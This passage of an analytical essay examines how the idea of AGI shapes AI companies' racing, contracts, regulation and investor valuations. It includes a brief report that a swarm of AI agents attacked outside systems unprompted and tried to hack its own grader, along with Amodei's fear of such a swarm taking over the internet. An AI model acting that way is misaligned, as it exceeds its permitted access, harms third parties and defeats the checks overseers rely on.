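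In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited this promise as a check on racing, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to limit the temptation to deploy something dangerous for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it reorganised in 2025. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out a new list of commitments that omits the promise to stop and assist. Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

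Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, which remained unchanged in the charter on its website in June, but it had not acted on the promise either. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded laboratory, overtook OpenAI during 2026, and OpenAI went on competing. OpenAI could reply that nobody had shown Anthropic to be within two years of AGI. That reply is awkward because OpenAI's chief executive said in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI, and a rival that has overtaken it ought to be close as well.

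Altman has come close to endorsing the critics. In an April 2026 post on his personal blog, quoted by Euronews, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. However, he was blaming the prospect of controlling AGI, which could tempt people whatever the technology was called.

### The contract that depended on AGI

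For several years, the term AGI had legal consequences worth billions of dollars. In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power. It said the obvious way to raise it, building a product, would mean changing its focus, so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Investors could profit from the early systems, but AGI would remain under the control of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity.

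The label therefore mattered in a way that it does not in a speech. The same software, running on the same machines, would be Microsoft's to sell if it fell short of AGI and not if it qualified. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through OpenAI's announcements and press reports:

| Date | What depended on AGI | How to tell that AGI had arrived |
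|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights | No public test beyond the charter's definition |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | Microsoft's commercial rights | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 at the latest | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it |
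| April 2026 | Nothing | None needed |

The charter's test of "most economically valuable work" is too vague to settle a dispute this large. OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early, because it would get its technology back, while Microsoft would gain by denying for as long as possible that AGI had been reached.

The news site The Information reported that the 2023 agreement replaced the loose test with a financial one. Under the contract, AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion, the maximum total profit to which the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. At its August 2025 revenue rate of $13 billion a year, OpenAI would have needed almost eight years to take in that much, even with no costs. The test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a system that could do any scientist's job would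 not have counted if OpenAI had given it away, while a much narrower one might have if it sold well enough.

The October 2025 revision gave the decision to experts without setting the criteria they would use. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they abandoned the arrangement. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone.

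The AGI clause is the clearest case of the term "AGI" itself having consequences, but those consequences concerned who owned the technology. It is much less certain whether the clause made anyone build faster. It gave OpenAI a reason to reach AGI sooner, or at least to say that it had, and it gave Microsoft a reason to earn what it could beforehand and to develop its own models. Neither company has published anything that shows how far these motives affected its research.

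The end of the clause also did not lead to any visible slowdown. The companies said in the same announcement that they were still adding gigawatts of data centre capacity. This is weak evidence, because the amendment also let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider, which would encourage it to grow regardless of the clause.

The two companies knew as much about AGI as anyone and had a large amount of money at stake. They tried using a profit threshold and a panel of experts to determine when AGI had been reached, but eventually replaced that condition with fixed dates. OpenAI said the new terms were more predictable. Governments that base a strategy on being first to AGI have the same problem recognising it, and they have no agreed panel to consult.

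### Slowing down while staying ahead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

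He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. Now, he argues, an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once;
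- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

Under the plan, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, because a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. This limit is tight, because Raschka and Epoch AI measured lags of only three or four months in 2026. Four months is a sixth to a third of the one or two years that Amodei wants. If American labs slowed to three quarters of their previous speed and Chinese labs did not slow down, a four-month lead would be gone in 16 months.

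That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would not slow down too, but Anthropic's own complaints suggest that they might. In July the company urged the American government to tighten export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If Chinese labs depend on copying American models, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and the limit would be less strict than the calculation implies.

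Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks that the United States has more room to slow down. He argues that its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. As AI gets better at research and other work, more chips can do the work of more people, so the advantage should become more valuable during a slowdown. He considers several ways this could fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls ceasing to work.

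In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what a lead in AI consists of, how large it would have to be or how long it would have to last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and hospitals. Amodei warns of AI-driven drones, but a model with a high benchmark score does not by itself give a country the minerals, aircraft and trained units it would need to use them. Bauschard would not count a higher place on a leaderboard as a serious strategic advantage, but he would count a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that the other side could neither detect nor recover from.

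Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. This objection is weaker, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei covers both possibilities, although he does not say how likely either is.

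The most serious criticism of Amodei's plan is that it could provoke Beijing. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei regards an overwhelming American lead as a safety margin, but China could see it as a reason to act before it is too late. The third step of his plan also needs China's cooperation, and his demand for tighter chip controls makes that harder to get.

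In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Companies in both countries have been building AI for years, so the sentence makes sense only if "AI" means something nobody has built yet, which makes it a threshold like AGI.

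He also conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field". He values the lead because it lets Anthropic draw other companies into a "race to the top", in which they copy its safety practices. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on the same competition for staff that pushes companies to hurry.

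### Agreements among rivals

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies. They argue, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), that customers pay for models that keep improving, so they get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve those models more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort.

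Nobody has yet proved that there was an agreement. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything, and a court may decide that these four made no promises. But the threat of such a suit is enough to make company lawyers cautious. Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the labs, or at least enable them.

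The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself. They also don't object if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does, and companies don't control whether the government adopts regulation.

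The American government did not want to make such a rule. In mid-September Trump rejected the proposal to slow down, mainly because of competition with China, according to *American AI Giants Grow More Hawkish* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha's retelling of a Guardian report. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

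*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan but omits the limits on speed in the second. In Gan's model, this kind of accord does not slow the race.

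The obstacles to restraint thus have different causes. Antitrust law would discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down even without any talk of AGI. Trump's refusal rests at least partly on race framing, since he justified it by claiming that whoever wins AI wins.

### Customers, staff and computing power

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes the contest without mentioning a finish line. In Karpf's account, a handful of largely unregulated companies are racing for market share and investors' money, and Anthropic is winning. He allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading company has a commercial reason to favor a slower race, which would help it keep its lead. Altman and Musk also supported the idea without having that reason, although public support required little of them.

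Slowing down would be expensive. If Anthropic held back a model for safety work and a tenth of its annual revenue moved to a competitor, it would lose about $6.5 billion. A loss that size would hurt whether or not anyone at the company believed in AGI. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) recounts how, within about two weeks in June 2026, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast to control, released their most powerful models so far, offered developers free tools and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The warnings may have been sincere, but the companies still released their products on a commercial schedule.

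The need for computing power pushed OpenAI toward commercial motives long before it had many customers. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding at the start, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By OpenAI's account, it raised less than $45 million from him as a nonprofit and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk later wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Donors were not going to provide that much, and OpenAI went on to partner with Microsoft. Its founders had entered the race because of where they believed it would lead, but the cost of staying in it gave them the same commercial motives as everybody else.

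The companies' leaders also disagree about China, but there is no obvious difference in how fast they build. According to Guancha, Amodei is the most outspoken about beating China, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg treat the contest more as a matter of business and economics, and Hassabis rarely mentions China in public. All four run companies developing frontier models as fast as they can, which suggests that race framing about China does not determine their pace. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of believing that AGI is a finish line, because none of the four dismisses the idea of AI that surpasses people.

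Demand from current customers does not fully explain the speed either. In his April principles, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small, and attributed the spending to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". A company can spend on that scale only if the people who finance it also expect much larger revenue later.

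## AGI promises, investors and market prices

In the spring of 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman at a public event how OpenAI planned to make money. He said he had no idea. OpenAI had never had any revenue, and it had made investors only a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that was all right, but he actually believed it would happen.

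### Raising money before there was a product

The technology journalist Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, a study for the AI Now Institute, argues from this exchange that the promise of AGI took the place of a business model. He went through OpenAI's announcements and concluded that the company mostly used the term at important points in its fundraising, or when it wanted to remind reporters of what was at stake. These are some of the entries in his timeline:

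| Date | Stated goal | Money |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI: "digital intelligence" and "human-level AI" | Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon and others back the launch |
| April 2018 | OpenAI: AGI, in its new charter | Eleven months before OpenAI sets up a company that can take investment |
| July 2019 | OpenAI: "beneficial AGI", in a headline | $1 billion from Microsoft |
| May 2021 | Anthropic: "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI | $124 million, a record for a company trying to build all-purpose AI |

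The order of events at OpenAI fits Merchant's account. Its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, put AGI at the centre of its charter a year later, and then changed the company's structure so that it could raise the money. But the first and last rows show that investors and donors also funded much the same ambition under other names. Merchant also doesn't compare the periods when OpenAI was looking for money with periods when it wasn't. There are few such periods to study, because a company with such large computing bills nearly always needs to raise more.

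His account of the 2010s gives another reason to doubt that the word was essential. Interest rates were close to zero for most of the decade, and investors had got used to financing companies such as Uber and WeWork, which lost money every year but promised enormous scale. Neither promised AGI. By 2022 rates were rising, the industry had gone years without a big new kind of product, and cryptocurrency and the metaverse had disappointed, so investors had reasons to want a new story, whatever its name. Choosing a name to please funders is also an old habit in the field. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a 1956 summer study.

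Altman's soft promise counts as hype because it went far beyond the evidence available in 2019. It was unusually candid, though, since anyone who invested after hearing his answer knew that the company had no plan for making money. Merchant thinks it doesn't matter whether OpenAI's leaders believed what they said, because the story worked as marketing either way. That is fair as an explanation of what attracted the money. The leaders' beliefs matter more for predicting what they would do with the money, because people who believe in AGI will keep spending on it when a cynic would take the profits.

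OpenAI eventually found a way to earn revenue without an AGI's advice, by selling subscriptions and access to its models. By late 2024 it expected revenue of about $3.4 billion a year, and investors valued it at $157 billion, about 46 times that amount.

### What SpaceX offered the public

In 2026 AI developers began selling shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so a prospectus is a more careful record of the company's promises than speeches are.

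SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI company xAI in February, went first. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an expected price of $135 a share, which valued the whole company at about $1.77 trillion, or 95 times its 2025 revenue. The glossary defines "frontier model" and "Kardashev Type II", a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, but it has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. The summary of the AI business uses neither term.

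SpaceX does use race framing, however. It writes that the operators "best positioned to win the AI race" are those that can divide computing power efficiently between training models and running them. By this it means having more data centres and a lower cost for each piece of text a model produces. Cement and steel firms get ahead in the same way, and this kind of competition implies no end point.

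SpaceX's AI claims look very large beside its AI business:

| Part of SpaceX | 2025 revenue | 2025 capital spending | Market it says it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.37 trillion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion | $26.5 trillion |

AI accounted for 17 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, 61 per cent of its capital spending and 93 per cent of its claimed market. The $3.2 billion in AI revenue overstates what the models earn, because it includes the social network X. In the first quarter of 2026 the AI segment took in $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone once took in per quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

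Business applications account for $22.7 trillion, most of the AI market that SpaceX claims. If this is a yearly figure, as such estimates usually are, it is about three quarters of what the American economy produces in a year. Businesses would pay that much only if AI did a large part of the work that they now pay people to do. SpaceX's estimate therefore assumes something close to AGI, as OpenAI defines it, without naming it. In a standard risk factor, SpaceX warns investors that its estimates of future markets may prove inaccurate.

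Investors seem to have paid for at least part of this future. Keith Snyder, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), attributed 71 per cent of SpaceX's valuation to xAI, and said that he could not reach the market price of about $2 trillion even by assuming "almost comical growth for AI". At the offering price, 71 per cent comes to $1.25 trillion, about 390 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor in AI, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times what SpaceX's AI segment earned in 2025. Adding it to the 2025 figure cuts that multiple from 390 to about 69. The payments are the best-documented part of SpaceX's new AI revenue, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so shareholders can't count on receiving them for three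 years.

### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic filed its own prospectus on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of "advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity. The cover uses neither "AGI" nor "powerful AI", the term Dario Amodei prefers.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had substantial revenue to report. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The updated accounts of 2 November showed revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months, about $17 billion of it from the third quarter (CNBC, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*).

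Most of the $104 billion net loss in the same accounts comes from bookkeeping, so it isn't proof of a bubble. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are debts that lenders can exchange for shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss. In the first half of the year, these adjustments made up $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion net loss. The operating loss was $693 million.

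The pitch to investors still includes a belief in a threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. As in Altman's soft promise of 2019, a future AI is supposed to secure the company's position. The difference is that Anthropic already uses its models for much of its research, and METR found that the company's progress had sped up. The only parts of the claim that go beyond the evidence are the assumptions that the loop will keep working and that whoever closes it first will stay ahead.

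Anthropic also warned investors about its own technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. The AI Now Institute might see these warnings as more advertising, since they imply that the technology is powerful. A more ordinary explanation for the length is that companies list every conceivable danger so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, writing that it mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

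Legal caution may also explain why the term AGI appears so rarely in these documents. A company that promises to build something nobody can define risks being sued, and it can still talk about AGI in interviews. The wording of a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what investors believe. Their reactions to news are more informative. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only 45 per cent higher than in the second quarter, the estimate of its value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the drop was small because people already knew that customers had disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. These traders evidently cared about sales and rival products, though a single reaction in a small market doesn't prove much.

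### Betting on AGI

Some investors bet on AGI directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner named his hedge fund after *Situational Awareness*, the essay in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and that its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year.

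His fund is the clearest case of an AGI forecast attracting money, since he was known for the forecast. The fund's success is weak evidence that the forecast is right, because it invested in businesses that benefit from building data centres, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. Their shares go up when construction speeds up, even if AGI never arrives. A bet on AGI itself would need an asset whose price depends on little else. Economists have suggested long-term government bonds.

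The reasoning starts with ordinary saving. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is how much people prefer having things now to having them later, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how much they dislike having a lot in some years and little in others. Let *ρ* be 1 per cent and *θ* be 1. If people expect consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year, the rate is 3 per cent. If they expect 30 per cent, which some economists use as a threshold for explosive growth, the rate is 31 per cent.

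No government bond pays close to 31 per cent after inflation, but investors may still see some chance of explosive growth. If growth is 2 per cent for ten years and then jumps to 30 per cent for the next twenty, people will end up nearly 500 times richer, and an extra dollar from an old bond will be worth almost nothing to them. A 10 per cent chance of such a jump therefore takes about 10 per cent off the bond's price today. On a thirty-year bond, that adds only a third of a percentage point to the yield, the annual return at the current price.

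| Chance of explosive growth from year 11 | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 25% | 3.95% |
| 50% | 5.30% |
| Certain | 21.67% |

The prospect of extinction has nearly the same effect, since nobody gains by saving for a future they won't live to see. Real yields should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and developed it in a later paper. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.) Using data from many countries, they found that long-term real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. Since real rates were low, they concluded that investors as a whole did not expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction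 within thirty years.

Their conclusion is strong evidence against the view that investors in general are sure AGI is coming soon, but much weaker evidence that they don't give it a 10 per cent chance, because the third of a percentage point this would add to yields is hard to detect among the other things that move them. Real yields on 30-year American bonds rose by more than two percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. That is about as much as a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth would add in the example.

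The formula also treats the whole population as one person who shares in the growth. But people who expect AI to take their jobs, or expect the gains to go to a few shareholders, have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. And a trader who is sure that bonds are mispriced might have to hold a losing position for ten years before other investors agree. Chow and colleagues reply that believers don't have to wait, because anyone who expects to be rich or dead in fifteen years should borrow as much as possible at today's interest rates. Few people seem to do this, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow against a forecast.

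*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines changes in American bond yields, rather than their level, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on both government and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each new model had persuaded investors that explosive growth was closer. Using a version of the economic model above, Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall to mean that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think that the extreme outcomes, extinction and a world without scarcity, were less likely.

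This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every product launch feeds investor hype about AGI, at least in the bond market. But the sample contains only a modest number of releases, and a lot of other economic news arrives in the weeks after each one. A fall in yields also doesn't show how strongly investors believed in AGI beforehand, since even a good model can disappoint people who expected a better one. In the example above, cutting the chance of explosive growth from 10 to 9 per cent would lower the 30-year yield by about 0.04 points, so investors could still hold most of their belief in AGI after a sizeable fall in yields.

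Bond yields also can't show whether investors expect a single winner. If investors think Anthropic will take all of OpenAI's customers, Anthropic's shares should rise, but the economy need not grow any faster and interest rates need not change. A simple interpretation of expensive AI shares and unremarkable bond yields is therefore that investors expect a few companies to make a great deal of money in an otherwise fairly normal world. They would then be optimistic about AI companies, perhaps excessively, without much belief in AGI as its enthusiasts describe it.

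### How much present customers are worth

By a rough estimate, Anthropic's existing customers account for about 12 per cent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in 2026. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, and Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which makes about $7.5 billion of profit. A company that had stopped growing might sell for 15 times its annual profit, which for Anthropic would be about $112 billion. If Anthropic stopped spending on growth and earned a margin of 30 per cent, as mature software companies often do, its existing customers would account for 32 per cent of the valuation.

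Investors are therefore paying mostly for growth. How much growth they need is a separate question from whether they need AGI. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI company are mainly computing. PitchBook inferred from computing data that the margin was already about 44 per cent. To reach the 2030 range, revenue would have to grow by 50 to 60 per cent a year from the third-quarter pace.

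That is a lot compared with Microsoft's total revenue of $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, but Anthropic's revenue grew by almost as much between the second and third quarters of 2026. The required total is also at most 2 per cent of the $22.7 trillion market that SpaceX claims for business applications. An investor could pay $965 billion for Anthropic while thinking that AI will never do more than help programmers, lawyers and accountants work faster, but would then find SpaceX's claims about its market hard to justify.

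Anthropic has also used little of its investors' money. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Customers have in effect paid for most of its spending. This is good evidence for the incentive reply, because a company that relied on promises would have used up its funding, as many internet start-ups did in the 1990s.

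Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a journalist for The Register, quoted by Tsai, puts them at nearly $1 trillion. The lower figure is almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Some of these contracts probably let Anthropic leave early, as the one with SpaceX does, and the payments will be spread over several years. Even so, the commitments make sense only if demand keeps growing very fast, which Anthropic expects partly because of "closing the loop."

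Expectations about future AI therefore have the most influence on the investment that critics worry about, the construction of new data centres. If demand grew by 55 per cent a year from the third-quarter pace, revenue over the next five years would total about $980 billion, which would cover the commitments but leave little for staff and other expenses. A forecast of continued rapid growth, even without AGI, is thus enough to make the contracts look affordable, though only narrowly, and they look cautious to people who believe in AGI.

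A forecast about AI matters less once a company has signed contracts based on it. If Anthropic's managers decided next year that self-improving AI was decades away, the company would still owe its suppliers money and need rapid sales growth to pay them, so it would have a strong reason to release models quickly. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, which protects them from impatient shareholders but not from the company's obligations to suppliers. A forecast can therefore become an ordinary commercial incentive to race, which is one reason the two are hard to separate in the accounts afterwards.

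### Warnings of a bubble

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated in *AI's $600B Question* how much revenue AI would have to generate to justify the spending on data centres. He doubled Nvidia's expected annual sales of data centre chips, about $150 billion, because chips make up about half the cost of running a data centre. He then doubled the result so that the companies renting the computers could earn a 50 per cent margin. The total was $600 billion a year, while OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI, had annual revenue of $3.4 billion.

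The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how many tasks AI could perform profitably and how much money it would save on each, and found that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, too small a gain for customers to pay trillions for. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said valuations of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched and the risk of a sharp market correction had increased.

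Some of the revenue Cahn was looking for has since appeared. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic alone earns about $68 billion a year, twenty times what OpenAI earned when he wrote. That is still only about a ninth of $600 billion, and the required revenue has risen because spending on chips has grown. Acemoglu's estimate relied on studies of early chatbots that helped people with short tasks. Models that finish a day's programming on their own can do many more tasks profitably, but a company's fast growth does not show that the economy has become more productive.

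The speed of that growth and customers' repeat purchases are evidence that the boom is not all hype, but a crash is still possible. AI companies depend on each other as customers and suppliers, so trouble at one of them spreads quickly. If Anthropic's sales fell, it could end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would lose most of the revenue that supports the value of its AI segment. PitchBook expects investors to judge OpenAI, which has also filed to sell shares, partly by the margins that Anthropic discloses. It estimates that a gross margin below 35 per cent would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. A price war with Chinese open-weight models could reduce the margin from 44 to 35 per cent, and that drop would have little to do with belief in AGI.

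A high price by itself doesn't prove that investors have been fooled. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that uncertainty about a company's growth makes its shares worth more. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors want a return of 10 per cent. If they know that the payment will grow by 6 per cent a year, the share is worth $1 divided by 0.04 (the return minus the growth rate), or $25. If growth is equally likely to be 4 or 8 per cent, the share is worth either $16.67 or $50, which averages $33.33. Expected growth is 6 per cent in both cases, but the uncertain share is worth a third more because faster growth would raise its value by more than slower growth would reduce it.

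Nobody knows how fast AI companies will grow, and that uncertainty is part of why even sensible investors would pay high prices for their shares. Once their growth becomes clear, most of these shares will turn out to have been overpriced, and people will say that it was obvious. But a crash wouldn't prove that the claims about AI were wrong. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value between late 1999 and late 2001, yet the people who had said that it would change shopping were right.

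This argument can be used to defend almost any price, so it doesn't prove that AI shares are fairly valued. It does mean that critics should challenge specific claims instead of prices, such as SpaceX's $26.5 trillion figure instead of its share price. When SpaceX published that figure, its AI segment was taking in about $3 billion a year, including revenue from advertisements on X.

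## What happens when a label is adopted or dropped

Legal caution may explain why prospectuses rarely mention AGI, but several AI industry leaders have also distanced themselves from the term in interviews and essays, where they were freer to use it. This shift is a rough test of the incentive reply, which predicts that their companies would carry on as before.

### Going off AGI

Dario Amodei was early to move away from the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it imprecise, said it had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and said he preferred "powerful AI". In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce their own AGI milestones. He said the real benchmark was whether the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year.

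Sam Altman's retreat from the term "AGI" is hard to date. On 5 January 2025 Bloomberg published an interview in which he said that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five levels of capability, because each level would count as AGI to some people. Yet within a day or so of that interview, he published a blog post saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In June he told a conference that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", and that he cared far less about whether people declared "AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028 than about "one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential", according to AI Magazine (2025). In August he told CNBC that the term was not super useful. He has also said that OpenAI might already have achieved AGI, according to Windows Central, and OpenAI did not treat that as a reason to stop.

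In April 2025, according to the blog enlightenedspectator, Eric Schmidt told a conference that AGI would arrive in three to five years. That August, he and Selina Xu, a researcher in his office, urged Silicon Valley in the New York Times to stop obsessing over superhuman AI. They argued in part that America risked falling behind China, which was concentrating on using existing technology. Like the White House officials who rejected AGI, Schmidt and Xu still treated AI as a race after giving up AGI as the goal.

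The retreat was also partial. Altman still wrote of "other AGI efforts" in April 2026, and Chinese founders such as Liang Wenfeng were using the term more openly than ever. A comparison of the periods before and after August 2025 is therefore between a lot of AGI talk and somewhat less of it.

### New names for the goal

Some companies adopted a more ambitious label. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. At the end of June 2025 he put the company's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably be "the decisive period for determining the path this technology will take". In September he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. These later statements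 come close to finish-line belief, which doesn't depend on the term AGI.

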